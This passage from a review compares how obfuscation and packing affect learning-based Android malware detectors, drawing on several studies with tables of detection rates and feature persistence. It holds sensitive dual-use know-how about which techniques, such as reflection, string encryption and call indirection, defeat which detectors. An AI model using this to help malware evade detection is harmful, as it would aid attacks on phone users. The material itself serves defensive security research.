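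Differences between feature extractors may explain why two studies found such different effects from reflection. Demontis and colleagues obfuscated malware with DexGuard and expected most of Drebin's features to survive reflection, because DexGuard's reflection does not encrypt the names of Android's methods. Drebin's detection rate hardly changed. Molina-Coronado and colleagues, however, measured an API persistence of 0.985 with ObfuscAPK but only 0.487 with AAMO and 0.407 with DroidChameleon. The most altered features were common methods such as toString, append, equals and length, which are weak evidence of whether an app is malicious. For the graph-based detector in *VOLTRON* (2025), the detection rate was 4.78% under reflection, much lower than the 59.65% under string encryption.

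Reflection even lowered the persistence of permissions, to 0.799 with DroidChameleon. Molina-Coronado and colleagues explain that reflection can hide API calls that need a permission. Hiding those calls would not affect permissions declared in the manifest, so their extractor probably also inferred some permissions from the code.

### String encryption

Encryption reduced string persistence to 0.028 with ObfuscAPK and 0.009 with DroidChameleon, the lowest values in the experiment. The strings that changed most often were ordinary, such as "UTF-8", "phone", "title" and "type". Benign apps contain these strings too, and a classifier may use them as evidence that an app is harmless.

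Permissions and components did not change, and API functions hardly did (0.994 or more). The app gains encrypted constants and helper classes that decrypt them when it runs. Whether the helpers show up in a list of API calls depends on the tool. ObfuscAPK uses AES, a standard cipher, whereas DroidChameleon uses the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed amount. Demontis and colleagues note that DexGuard adds its own decryption routines, which are not part of Android's API and so do not add to Drebin's list of suspicious calls.

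In Drebin's feature set, string encryption mainly removes network addresses. These made up 3,777 of the 10,000 features that Demontis and colleagues kept in their version of the detector. An address survives if it is stored outside the encrypted text constants.

The effect on a linear detector is easy to compute. The following detector has five features with invented weights and flags an app if the weights plus a constant of −2.5 add up to zero or more.

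| Feature | Weight | Original app | After string encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission SEND_SMS | 0.9 | present | present |
| Call to sendTextMessage | 0.6 | present | present |
| Address of a known malicious server | 1.0 | present | absent |
| Text of a known malicious command | 0.7 | present | absent |
| Call to Cipher.getInstance | 0.4 | absent | present |

The original app scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 2.5 = 0.7, so the detector flags it. Encryption removes the strings that contributed 1.0 and 0.7, and adds a decryption call that contributes 0.4. The score falls to 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the detector classifies the app as benign.

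If training had instead given Cipher.getInstance a weight of 1.1, the encrypted app would score 0.1 and the detector would still flag it. But a benign app that encrypts its strings would also get the 1.1 points and could become a false positive.

### Why high persistence does not guarantee a stable verdict

Persistence counts every feature equally, but a classifier may rely on only a few, so persistence can be high even when the score changes a lot. In the example above, the original and encrypted apps share two of five features, so persistence is 0.4. If the detector also has 95 features with a weight of zero, all present in both versions, the two versions share 97 of 100 features and persistence rises to 0.97, but the scores are still 0.7 and −0.6.

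In *A Deep Dive Inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2022) rebuilt Drebin and measured how few features it needs to perform almost as well as with the full set, using apps from several years. On the 2019 apps, its F-score was 0.979 with all 1,230,854 features and 0.972 with just 73. The 2019 malware was unusually uniform, since 79% of it carried the family label "jiagu", which is also the name of a packer. For the more varied malware of the other years, between 241 and 1,183 features were enough to come within 0.01 of the full-set score.

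Some of Drebin's most influential features were arbitrary names. In one malicious app from the 2019 collection, Daoudi and colleagues changed the name of a single activity, and Drebin stopped flagging the app. Component names and network addresses, which developers choose themselves, made up between 89% and 94% of the features in their four versions of Drebin. Most of these had almost no influence on the verdict, so which ones change may matter more than how many. With full knowledge of Drebin, Demontis and colleagues reduced its detection rate to 60% by changing only two features per app.

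Molina-Coronado and colleagues therefore used a second measure, insensitivity, which is the overlap between a classifier's verdicts on original apps and on their obfuscated versions. If P is the set of apps flagged in their original form and Q the set flagged in their obfuscated form, then

insensitivity = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|

For example, if a classifier flags 50 original apps and 40 obfuscated versions, with 36 apps flagged in both forms, insensitivity is 36/54, or 0.67. The paper does not state that it counts only flagged apps, but its lowest values are hard to explain otherwise. If benign verdicts also counted, a classifier that stopped flagging anything would still agree with its earlier verdicts on every app it had passed as benign.

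| Feature family | Renaming | Junk code and reordering | Call indirection | Reflection | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.986–1 | 1 | 1 | 0.674–1 | 1 |
| Components | 0.506–1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| API functions | 0.986–0.992 | 1 | 1 | 0.305–0.998 | 1 |
| Opcodes | 0.950–0.964 | 0.087–0.446 | 0.899–0.963 | 0.893–0.954 | 0.923–0.940 |
| Strings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.078–0.296 |
| File-related | 0.027–0.805 | 0.013–0.384 | 0.013–0.380 | 0.025–0.575 | 0.030–0.091 |
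| Ad hoc | 0.624–0.813 | 0.012–0.706 | 0.415–0.751 | 0.238–0.621 | 0.720–0.741 |

Some large losses are predictable from persistence. String encryption removed nearly all the strings, and the string classifier's insensitivity fell to 0.296 with ObfuscAPK and 0.078 with DroidChameleon. Junk code caused a similar loss for the opcode classifier.

File-related features show most clearly that verdicts can be unstable even when most feature values persist. On average, about 91% of their values stayed the same, but insensitivity was only 0.197. These features were only weakly related to whether an app was malicious, so the classifier probably relied on accidental details, such as file sizes, that change whenever a tool rebuilds an app. Ad hoc features had a similar problem under reflection, where at least 85% of their values stayed the same but insensitivity ranged from 0.238 to 0.621.

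Call indirection changed up to half of the API features, but insensitivity stayed at 1. Most of the changes were new methods with random names, and a classifier trained on clean apps has no rule that uses them. These results contradict Molina-Coronado and colleagues' conclusion that high insensitivity implies high persistence.

With reflection, API persistence was similar for AAMO (0.487) and DroidChameleon (0.407), but insensitivity was 0.998 for AAMO and 0.305 for DroidChameleon. AAMO probably replaced calls that the classifier hardly used.

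Insensitivity measures whether verdicts stay the same, not whether they are correct, so a classifier that flagged every app would score a perfect 1. Molina-Coronado and colleagues therefore considered insensitivity together with accuracy on clean apps when they selected features for their detector.

### Why tools that apply the same technique give different results

Tools that implement the same technique can differ in many ways, including which code they change. For reflection, DroidChameleon replaces every call to a package on a fixed list, while ObfuscAPK and AAMO check each call more carefully, so DroidChameleon hides more calls. For renaming, ObfuscAPK treats all the code in the APK as eligible, whereas AAMO is designed to skip Android's own code. AAMO's check catches packages that begin with "android" but misses those that begin with "com.android".

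Tools also put new code in different places. For call indirection, DroidChameleon puts its intermediate methods in a separate helper class. ObfuscAPK and AAMO add them to the class that makes the call, and follow different naming schemes. An extractor can therefore get quite different API features from the same app, depending on which tool obfuscated it.

Some of the largest changes may come from faulty obfuscation. All three tools altered Android or Java library code inside the apps, and Molina-Coronado and colleagues warn that this can stop an app from working. They counted an app as successfully obfuscated if the tool could rebuild it, and they report no test of whether it still ran properly. Broken malware is harmless, so if some of the apps DroidChameleon obfuscated no longer worked, its results would overstate the threat from reflection.

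A study that uses only one obfuscation tool can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Reflection would seem harmless to a classifier based on API functions if the study used only AAMO, but very damaging if it used only DroidChameleon.

Except for junk code and reordering, the tools also use no randomness, so the same input always gives the same output. If two malicious apps contain the same server address, the same tool encrypts it to the same unreadable string in both. This doesn't help a detector trained only on clean apps, but the two apps still share a feature.

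### A detector built from the features that survive

Molina-Coronado and colleagues selected feature families that scored at least 0.85 on both average insensitivity and accuracy on clean apps, where accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign apps correctly passed. Permissions, API functions and strings qualified. The team trained a random forest on the same 2,556 clean apps as before, using all the permissions and the 2,000 most useful features from each of the other two families.

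They compared it with Drebin and with RevealDroid, an earlier detector that its designers had described as resistant to obfuscation.

| Detector | Detection rate, clean | Detection rate, obfuscated | False positive rate, clean | False positive rate, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, API functions and strings | 92.0% | 88.9% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| Drebin | 91.4% | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
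| RevealDroid | 85.6% | 83.2% | 11.7% | 12.0% |

The new detector did best on obfuscated apps, mostly because it was already the best on unobfuscated ones. Obfuscation lowered its detection rate by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for Drebin and 2.4 for RevealDroid. Its detection rate on obfuscated malware was only 1.3 points higher than Drebin's. Its false positive rate was 4.4 points lower than Drebin's on obfuscated apps, but it was already 3.8 points lower on unobfuscated ones.

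Combining feature families made the detector more robust. A detector that used only API functions fell from 92.8% to 85.8%, mainly because of reflection. Permissions and strings still provided evidence when reflection hid API calls, and permissions and API functions did the same when encryption hid strings. Adding components and opcodes left the detection rate on obfuscated malware at 88.9% and raised false positives from 4.4% to 5.6%.

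For the new detector, both detection and false positives were lower on obfuscated apps than on clean ones, so obfuscation seems to have made apps look more benign overall. However, some techniques worked on more apps than others, so the two test sets contained different mixes of apps, which could account for part of the drop.

The comparison gives the new detector a slight advantage, because Molina-Coronado and colleagues chose its feature families by how well they had performed on the same apps later used for testing. The classifier had not trained on any obfuscated apps, but they had used obfuscated apps to choose its features. A test with new apps and a fourth obfuscator would show whether its small lead over Drebin remains.

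The 88.9% result also averages over five techniques, some of which barely affect these features. Junk code and reordering leave permissions, API functions and strings unchanged, and call indirection mostly adds API names that the classifier ignores. Detection must therefore have been below 88.9% for at least one of the other techniques.

More importantly, each app in the experiment was modified with only one technique. The detector works well partly because a single technique rarely damages more than one of its three feature families. A combination of techniques could damage two or three, but Molina-Coronado and colleagues didn't test combinations because there were too many. Demontis and colleagues did combine renaming, string encryption, reflection and class encryption in DexGuard. Drebin still detected at least 90% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate, because the manifest remained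 almost intact. But some of their test malware was also in the collection from which they drew their training apps, which probably made detection easier.

Neither experiment included full packing, which Molina-Coronado and colleagues name as a subject for future work.

The choice of apps is another limitation. The obfuscators failed more often on malware than on benign apps, so the remaining malware may be simpler than average. These failures also determined which apps were used for training and which for testing, so the two groups may differ more than they would have with a random split.

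The clean apps may also include some that R8 had already renamed, since APKiD misses much of R8's renaming. Renaming such an app again would remove little information, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of renaming. Current commercial obfuscators may also change more features than these tools did, or break fewer apps. Molina-Coronado and colleagues posted the first version of their study in October 2023, when DroidChameleon was already ten years old.

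## How much do published detectors lose on obfuscated apps?

Some published detectors perform exactly as well on obfuscated apps as on the originals, but others miss most of the obfuscated malware. In *A Comprehensive Study of Learning-based Android Malware Detectors under Challenging Environments*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared 13 detectors, counting variants of the same design separately. They collected 15,356 apps dated 2016 to 2020 from AndroZoo, about half of them malicious, and trained every detector on 80% of them. They then applied eight ObfuscAPK techniques separately to each of 800 malicious and 800 benign apps from the remaining 20%.

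As a control, one of the eight modifications used ObfuscAPK to disassemble and reassemble the DEX code without obfuscating it, which shows how much of a loss comes from rebuilding the app. The detectors performed similarly on unmodified apps, with F-scores from 0.937 to 0.959.

### Feature lists, call graphs and images

Five of the detectors use flat lists of features such as permissions and API calls, and their F-scores barely fell. The largest drop was 1.7%, for Drebin after class renaming, and none of the other four lost more than 1%. Gao and colleagues explain that these detectors take some of their features from the manifest or native libraries, whereas most obfuscation techniques modify only the DEX code. Even within the DEX code, a technique usually changes only a fraction of the listed features.

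The table gives the percentage by which the F-score fell for the other eight detectors.

| Detector | Input | Rebuild only | Class renaming | String encryption | Reflection | Call indirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgDroid | Image | 24.6% | 28.2% | 29.9% | 25.9% | 38.4% |
| MDMC | Image | 14.4% | 36.9% | 26.0% | 19.2% | 24.1% |
| MaMaDroid, by family | Call graph | 0.6% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 52.2% |
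| MaMaDroid, by package | Call graph | 0.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| APIGraph, by family | Call graph | 0.7% | 15.4% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 24.7% |
| APIGraph, by package | Call graph | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| MalScan | Call graph | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| EFCG | Call graph | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 3.7% |

ImgDroid lost a quarter of its F-score on apps that had been rebuilt but not obfuscated. It turns the bytes of the DEX file into coloured pixels, and rebuilding the file rearranges those bytes. Even under call indirection, where ImgDroid did worst, almost two thirds of the loss came from the rebuild. Without the rebuilt-only control, the whole loss would have looked like an effect of obfuscation. MDMC lost less from rebuilding, probably because its image is based on how often one byte value follows another, which depends less on where the bytes are in the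 file.

Rebuilding, junk code and reordering made almost no difference to the graph-based detectors. Call indirection did the most damage. It added 28% more nodes and 19% more edges to the apps' call graphs, while no other technique changed either number by more than 0.7%. But on the same larger graphs, one version of MaMaDroid lost half its F-score and the other only a twentieth, so the loss depends as much on how a detector summarises the graph as on the graph.

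MaMaDroid replaces each method in the call graph with the group it belongs to. The family version has 11 groups: nine from Android's documentation, one for the developer's own code, and one for code with obfuscated names. For each group, MaMaDroid calculates the share of its calls that go to every group, and uses these shares as features.

Suppose an app's own code makes ten calls, six to Android methods and four to other methods of its own, so the share that goes to Android is 0.6. Call indirection routes each call through an intermediate method, which also counts as the app's own code. The app's own code now makes 20 calls: ten to intermediates, six from intermediates to Android and four from intermediates to the original methods. The share that goes to Android falls to 0.3, although the app still does the same things.

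Renaming can also affect MaMaDroid by moving classes from the group for the developer's own code into the group for obfuscated names. Gao and colleagues attribute the family version's larger losses to its coarse features. The family version uses 11 × 11 = 121 shares, while the package version uses 368 × 368 = 135,424.

### Why selected API calls hold up better than code structure

In *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detectors under conditions closer to those in an app store. They collected 221,310 AndroZoo apps from 2011 to 2020 and used nine benign apps for every malicious one in both training and testing. They then applied four kinds of obfuscation separately to the test apps and kept the 1,303 apps that every technique could process. The table gives the F-scores.

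| Detector | Original | Renaming | Encryption | Code changes | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMDA | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| XMal | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Drebin | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| HinDroid | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| MalScan | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| HomDroid | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.706 | 0.728 | 0.739 |
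| SDAC | 0.563 | 0.538 | 0.552 | 0.495 | 0.552 |
| Kim et al. | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.611 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| MsDroid | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.356 | 0.494 |
| DeepRefiner | 0.692 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.297 | 0.612 |
| McLaughlin et al. | 0.750 | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.175 | 0.727 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.653 | 0.274 | 0.449 | 0.150 | 0.461 |

If the 1,303 apps kept the nine-to-one mix, only about 130 were malicious, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, but the large losses are clear. With that mix, a detector that flagged every app as malicious would have an F-score of 0.18. Code changes lowered the scores of both MaMaDroid and the detector by McLaughlin and co-workers below that.

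XMal and RAMDA check the code for hand-picked API calls. Liu and colleagues found that most of these calls go to Android's own methods, which the obfuscation in their test left mostly unchanged. MaMaDroid and MsDroid depend heavily on how the app's methods call one another. DeepRefiner and McLaughlin and colleagues' detector learn directly from the bytecode, so inserting or rearranging instructions changes their input.

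Detectors that use a call graph are not necessarily fragile, though. HinDroid, MalScan and MaMaDroid all start from API calls and the program graph, yet only MaMaDroid collapsed. MalScan measures how central each of 21,986 sensitive API calls is in the graph. Inserted methods can shift these values, as MalScan's 8.6% loss in Gao and colleagues' test suggests, but MalScan still tracks each sensitive call separately. MaMaDroid merges sensitive calls with all the other calls to the same family or package.

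The scores of XMal and RAMDA did not change at all under obfuscation, probably because the test left their features untouched. The results therefore don't show how these detectors would cope with a tool that hides the selected calls. RAMDA was also one of the least accurate detectors on unmodified apps, with a precision of 0.516 on the full test set, which means nearly half of its alarms were false.

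A result for VOLTRON suggests that detection may fall sharply when a tool does hide the calls. Like XMal, VOLTRON concentrates on selected API calls. Its graphs contain only methods from a list of 658, chosen mostly because they need dangerous permissions. It detected 95.2% of unmodified malware, even though all the samples came from 54 families absent from training. When a tool called AVPass applied reflection to the malware, the detection rate fell to under 5%.

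VOLTRON's decision rule probably made this worse. It compares each app with 30 benign ones and flags it only if it is different enough. An app whose sensitive calls have disappeared from the graph may have little left to distinguish it. The published accuracy and precision imply a false positive rate of about 2% under reflection, so VOLTRON labelled almost every app benign.

VOLTRON's detection rate fell only to 91.1% under renaming and 94.8% under variable encryption. String encryption reduced detection far more, which *VOLTRON* attributes to encrypted API names and addresses that the analysis can no longer map to API calls. This explanation is doubtful because direct calls do not depend on string constants. The decryption code may also be a cause. VOLTRON's list of sensitive methods includes Java's cryptography functions, so decryption routines could add nodes to the graphs of both harmless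 and malicious apps. The false positive rate under string encryption works out to 5.6%, about twice the original 2.7%, which is consistent with this explanation.

The difference between XMal and VOLTRON under reflection is probably due more to the obfuscators than to the detectors. A detector based on selected API calls works well only if the app still makes those calls directly. In *Light up that Droid!*, ObfuscAPK's reflection left almost all API features unchanged, while DroidChameleon's changed more than half.

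### Do several kinds of input protect a detector?

Drebin uses features from both the manifest and the code, and Liu and colleagues' results help explain why it loses so little on obfuscated apps. They retrained it several times, leaving out one kind of feature each time. Its F-score fell from 0.722 to 0.622 without components and intents, but only to 0.691 without API calls and 0.702 without strings from the code. Much of Drebin's accuracy therefore comes from the manifest, which most code obfuscation does not change.

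But a model can also come to depend on an input that it does not need. The detector by Kim and co-workers combines permissions, components, API calls, opcodes and strings in a neural network, and was the most accurate of the 12 on the original versions of the 1,303 apps. Encryption cut its F-score from 0.795 to 0.611, more than Drebin's or HinDroid's. When Liu and colleagues trained it without strings, however, its F-score on the full test set was 0.725 instead of 0.726. The other inputs could evidently replace the strings, but a network trained with strings still suffered when encryption changed them. (The encryption may also have affected some other input, so this explanation is only probable.)

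Doan, Tien and colleagues (2025), in *DMLDroid*, designed a detector to avoid this problem. One neural network processes permissions and intents, another an image of the DEX file, and a third a sequence of API calls. The detector then weights the three results separately for each app, so that it can rely less on an input that looks unreliable. Doan and colleagues trained it on 70% of the 16,691 apps in the public CICMalDroid 2020 collection and obfuscated the rest with ObfuscAPK.

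DMLDroid's F-score was 0.987 on the original apps and between 0.990 and 0.993 on the obfuscated ones. Doan and colleagues also rebuilt two other detectors that combine several inputs. Changes to the code reduced the F-score of X. Li and co-workers' detector from 0.987 to 0.839 and Chimera's from 0.950 to 0.749. Chimera's score fell even though it also uses permissions and intents, which are a stable input. Doan and colleagues attribute this to Chimera's simple concatenation of its inputs, which cannot reduce the influence of a damaged one.

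DMLDroid's figures look better than they are because about three quarters of the apps are malicious. With that mix, a detector that flagged every app would have an F1 score of 0.863. Obfuscation also improved the results, which is odd. Used alone, the part of DMLDroid that processes API calls detected 92.5% of the original malware but 99.4% after renaming. Doan and colleagues point out that obfuscation cannot rename Android's own API methods. That would explain why detection didn't fall, but not why it rose. If ObfuscAPK failed on some of the apps, the remaining ones may have been easier to detect.

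Doan and colleagues' results for their image-based network also conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a rebuild alone is enough to disrupt such detectors. The network's F-score was 0.965 on the original apps and 0.968 after renaming, which also involves a rebuild. The two networks use different images, however. ImgDroid converts the whole bytecode, while Doan and colleagues use only the data section of the DEX file and shrink it to 64 by 64 pixels. The F-score may also hide some errors because malware makes up a large share of the apps. The published scores imply that Doan and colleagues' network wrongly flagged about 13% of the original benign apps.

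### Does stacking techniques add to the loss?

If each technique damages different features, applying several at once should do more harm than any of them alone. Before *Light up that Droid!*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022) tested this on eight detectors in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*. They trained the detectors on 3,360 malicious and 3,360 benign apps from 2012 to 2015. For the test, they used ObfuscAPK and AAMO to apply renaming, code changes (including reflection) and encryption, first separately and then together. The table gives the detection rates.

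| Detector | Main features | Original | Renaming | Code changes | Encryption | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Manifest, API calls, strings | 95.3% | 95.0% | 96.8% | 73.8% | 79.6% |
| DroidDet | Permissions, intents, API calls | 93.6% | 93.1% | 56.0% | 93.4% | 58.6% |
| MaMaDroid | Call graph | 93.0% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 92.0% | 53.3% |
| AndroDialysis | Permissions, intent filters | 84.8% | 79.3% | 37.6% | 43.1% | 45.9% |
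| HMMDetector | Opcodes | 82.4% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 80.2% | 91.1% |
| BasicBlocks | Blocks of instructions | 82.3% | 62.4% | 21.1% | 41.8% | 17.2% |
| ICCDetector | Intents, components | 80.0% | 24.6% | 66.7% | 66.8% | 27.9% |
| DroidDetector | Permissions, API calls | 47.2% | 15.4% | 4.9% | 13.3% | 15.7% |

Molina-Coronado and colleagues concluded that single techniques are generally less effective than the combination, which is true on average. The eight detectors' mean detection rate was 49% on the combination and 56% on code changes, the most damaging single technique on average. But six of the eight, all except BasicBlocks and MaMaDroid, had a lower detection rate on at least one single technique than on all three together.

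Both observations can hold because the detectors have different weaknesses. Renaming does most damage to ICCDetector, which depends on component names, but hardly affects DroidDet, which is vulnerable to changes in the code. A combination of techniques includes the one that damages each detector, so the average falls even if the other techniques add nothing against that detector.

MaMaDroid is the clearest case where combining obfuscation techniques increases the loss. It lost 19.7 percentage points under renaming, 19.3 under code changes, 1.0 under encryption and 39.7 under all three together. The combined loss is almost equal to the sum of the separate losses (40.0), apparently because renaming and code changes damage separate parts of its features.

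Doan and colleagues tested the same three groups of techniques together and found little more loss than from code changes alone. The detector by X. Li and co-workers had a detection rate of 73.1% after code changes and 70.0% after all three, while Chimera's rates were 61.9% and 61.7%. DMLDroid still detected 99.1% after all three. Code changes alone lowered the detection rate of their image-based network from 97.2% to 89.8%, but with renaming and encryption added it was 98.2%. Doan and colleagues suggest that encryption leaves recognisable patterns in the file. If that is right, adding a technique can help a detector by making the app look more unusual. They also cite earlier work in which most leading commercial antivirus products missed malware that combined several techniques, but those products use signatures and rules as well as learned models.

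Some of the results in the table cannot be due to obfuscation alone. AndroDialysis uses only permissions and intent filters, which changes to the code should not affect, yet its detection rate fell by more than half. Its false positive rate also fell, from 29.1% to 7.2%. Perhaps the tools could process only some of the apps, and those apps differed from the rest.

The test sample may also have included apps the detectors were trained on, because Molina-Coronado and colleagues drew it at random from their whole 2012–2015 collection, which had supplied the training apps. Any overlap would have given the detectors an advantage and would help explain why Drebin wrongly flagged 4.3% of the benign apps in the original test but only 1.2% of the renamed ones. These problems affect the comparison with the original apps more than the comparison between single and combined techniques, although different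 apps may have survived each treatment.

### Why the studies disagree

Three of the comparisons include Drebin, and encryption affected it differently in each. Gao and colleagues found a loss of 0.2%, the same as from rebuilding the apps without encryption. Liu and colleagues found that its F-score fell by about 4%. Molina-Coronado and colleagues found that its detection rate fell from 95.3% to 73.8% and its false positive rate tripled to 13.8%.

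Gao and colleagues encrypted only text constants in the code, while Molina-Coronado and colleagues also encrypted native libraries and asset files. The detectors may also differ, because researchers often have to write their own versions of published designs. Molina-Coronado and colleagues list strings in general among Drebin's features, but the strings in the original design were mainly network addresses. A version that uses more strings can lose more accuracy when they are encrypted.

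The main settings of the five studies are as follows.

| Study | Source of the apps | Malicious share of the test apps | Techniques combined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | AndroZoo, 2016–2020 | 50% | No |
| Liu and colleagues | AndroZoo, 2011–2020 | About 10% | No |
| Molina-Coronado and colleagues | Google Play, AppChina and VirusShare, 2012–2015 | About 50% | Yes |
| *VOLTRON* | KronoDroid, 2008–2020 | 50% | No |
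| Doan and colleagues | CICMalDroid 2020 | About 76% | Yes |

Class balance matters most when obfuscation causes false alarms. If a detector catches 90% of malware and its false positive rate rises from 5% to 10%, its F-score falls only from 0.92 to 0.90 when half the apps are malicious. The drop is from 0.94 to 0.93 with Doan and colleagues' mix of apps, but from 0.77 to 0.64 when one app in ten is malicious. Gao and colleagues' precision, recall and F-score are nearly always equal to the accuracy, which suggests that they averaged the scores over both classes. Their figures may therefore understate the loss even more than Liu and colleagues' F-scores, which are for malware only.

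A test can measure false alarms on obfuscated apps only if it includes obfuscated benign apps, as all five studies did. After code changes, HMMDetector detected 89.2% of the malware, more than before, but it also flagged 78.6% of the benign apps, up from 56.0%. A test with malware alone would have shown only the improvement in detection.

The choice of apps can affect a detector's score more than many obfuscation techniques do. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested six well-known detectors on apps from different periods between 2011 and 2023. On AndroZoo apps, the F-scores ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period, and every detector beat the others on some measure in at least one test. Switching from equal numbers of benign and malicious apps to nine benign apps per malicious one lowered the F-score by 19.7% on average. A score of 0.73 on obfuscated apps in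 one study and 0.95 in another is therefore weak evidence of which detector is more robust. Each detector's loss relative to its score on unmodified apps in the same study is a better guide.

Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive classifier that used only apps' package names, and it did about as well as the published detectors. It would probably fail once an obfuscator renamed the packages. A detector's high score on unmodified apps may depend on similarly incidental features, which would make its loss under obfuscation hard to predict from its design.

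Training data may also contribute to the disagreement, because a detector trained on some obfuscated apps may have learned to rely on features that survive obfuscation. Gao and colleagues did not screen their apps for obfuscation, as *Light up that Droid!* did, and they acknowledge that some were probably obfuscated. As a check, they assembled a separate collection by hand without any obfuscated apps and reached the same conclusions. Occasional obfuscated apps in the training set therefore seem to matter little. This finding does not cover deliberate training on an obfuscator's output, which amounts to a defence.

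Another difference is the threshold at which a detector flags an app. Obfuscation may lower the scores of all apps by a similar amount without changing their order. At a fixed threshold, the detector then misses more malware but raises fewer false alarms. This happened to AndroDialysis under the combined techniques, when its detection rate fell by 39 percentage points and its false positive rate by 20. A lower threshold might recover some of the missed malware. If researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F-score on the obfuscated apps, their results would omit this part of the loss. A detector in use applies the same threshold to obfuscated and ordinary apps, so the loss at a fixed threshold is closer to what its users would experience.

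The results for reflection show that the choice of obfuscator matters too. Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment with Allatori, a commercial obfuscator, and found similar patterns across the three types of detector. Their ranking of feature lists, call graphs and images is therefore less likely to depend on ObfuscAPK, but tools could still differ greatly on a single technique.

An app can be rebuilt successfully and still fail to run. Liu and colleagues kept apps that all four techniques could process, which tests whether the tool worked, not whether the apps still ran. Doan and colleagues tested the adversarial examples they had made by changing permissions and intents. They installed each one in an emulator, generated random user input and compared its logged behaviour with the original's. More than 95% still worked, but Doan and colleagues report no such check for the obfuscated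 apps. Some of the measured losses may therefore come from broken malware that poses no threat.

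## What can a static detector still read in a packed app?

A packer stores an app's code in a form that neither Android nor a feature extractor can use until a loader restores it. The parts of the APK that stay readable are mostly those Android needs before the loader runs, such as the list of permissions and components.

### How a packed app starts

Dong and colleagues describe the loader as part of a wrapper app, which Android starts in place of the original. After the wrapper hands over to the restored code, the app works as it did before, apart from a slower start. *What Did You Pack in My App?*, by a different group (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2022), reports start times measured on one phone. The original apps took 303 milliseconds to start on average, and the versions from the slowest packer took 532.

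*Things You May Not Know About Android (Un)Packers* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains how the wrapper runs first. Android creates an application object for every app before it starts any of the app's screens or services, and several commercial packers replace this object with their own. The replacement loads the packer's native libraries, unpacks the original code and restores the runtime environment it expects. A commercial loader usually also checks that nobody has altered the app's files and that the app is not running in an emulator or under a debugger.

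Unpacking can take several rounds, with each piece of restored code restoring the next. Duan and colleagues counted four rounds for two commercial packers, nine for a third and 40 for Tencent's. About 1.3% of the malware from 2015 that used a custom packer needed more than 1,000 rounds. Extra rounds make it harder to recover the code from memory, but they don't affect a static extractor, because the first layer hides everything beneath it.

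### Whole files, single methods and private instruction sets

The simplest packers encrypt whole DEX files and store them among the app's assets or resources. Some apps hide only part of their code this way. A DEX file can refer to only about 65,000 methods, so Android lets large apps spread their code over several files. According to Quarkslab, the banking malware FluBot stored additional DEX files in encrypted form. An extractor can still process whatever code is in the main DEX file of such an app.

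More elaborate packers restore one method at a time. They interfere with the Android runtime, the part of the system that executes apps, and put a method's bytecode in place just before the app calls it, so the complete code need never be in memory at once. *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* reports that current commercial packers release code on demand in this way, which defeats most tools that try to copy it from memory. A static extractor might get slightly more from such an app than from one with fully encrypted DEX files. If the packer leaves the emptied methods in a readable file, their names survive, and the file's list of API methods might too.

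Packers that use code virtualization translate the bytecode into a private instruction set and never restore the original, because an interpreter inside the app executes the translated version directly. Quarkslab explains that this instruction set differs between products and often between builds, so the same method can turn into different bytes in two packed apps. Some services convert the DEX code to C++ instead. According to Li et al. (2018), on phones that compile apps to machine code, a packer can also keep the bytecode permanently encrypted and release only the compiled version.

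The packing technique often depends on what the developer pays. *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* found that free plans typically include DEX encryption, while virtualization and conversion to C++ belong to paid plans. The same version of an app can therefore exist in several packed forms, each with different static features.

### What is left in the APK

A packed app's manifest should still list the permissions the app requests and most of its original components, even though the code behind them is missing. Android reads the manifest before it runs any of the app's code, so the packer has to leave it readable. Dong, Liu and colleagues explain that activities, services and content providers must appear there, and that broadcast receivers are the only components an app can register while it runs. Molina-Coronado and colleagues did not measure which features survive packing, so this is a fairly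 confident prediction based on how a packed app starts.

The certificate usually survives packing as well. The developer uploads an APK to the packing service, downloads the packed version and signs it again, so both versions can carry the same certificate. Some resources stay readable because Android needs them to display the app's icon and name, but Quarkslab reports that protection tools can encrypt others, including layouts, images and raw data files. The app's own native libraries may also stay readable. Tencent, for example, encrypts them only in its paid plan.

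The table applies this to the seven feature families from *Light up that Droid!*, for an app whose DEX files are all hidden.

| Feature family | What an extractor finds after packing |
|---|---|
| Permissions | The app's own permissions, plus any that the packer added |
| Components | The app's own components and intent filters, plus the packer's |
| API functions | Calls in the loader |
| Opcodes | Instruction pairs in the loader |
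| Strings | Text in the loader and in any readable resources |
| File-related | The packer's libraries and encrypted files, plus the app's remaining files |
| Ad hoc | The app's certificate, plus reflection, cryptography and data paths in the loader |

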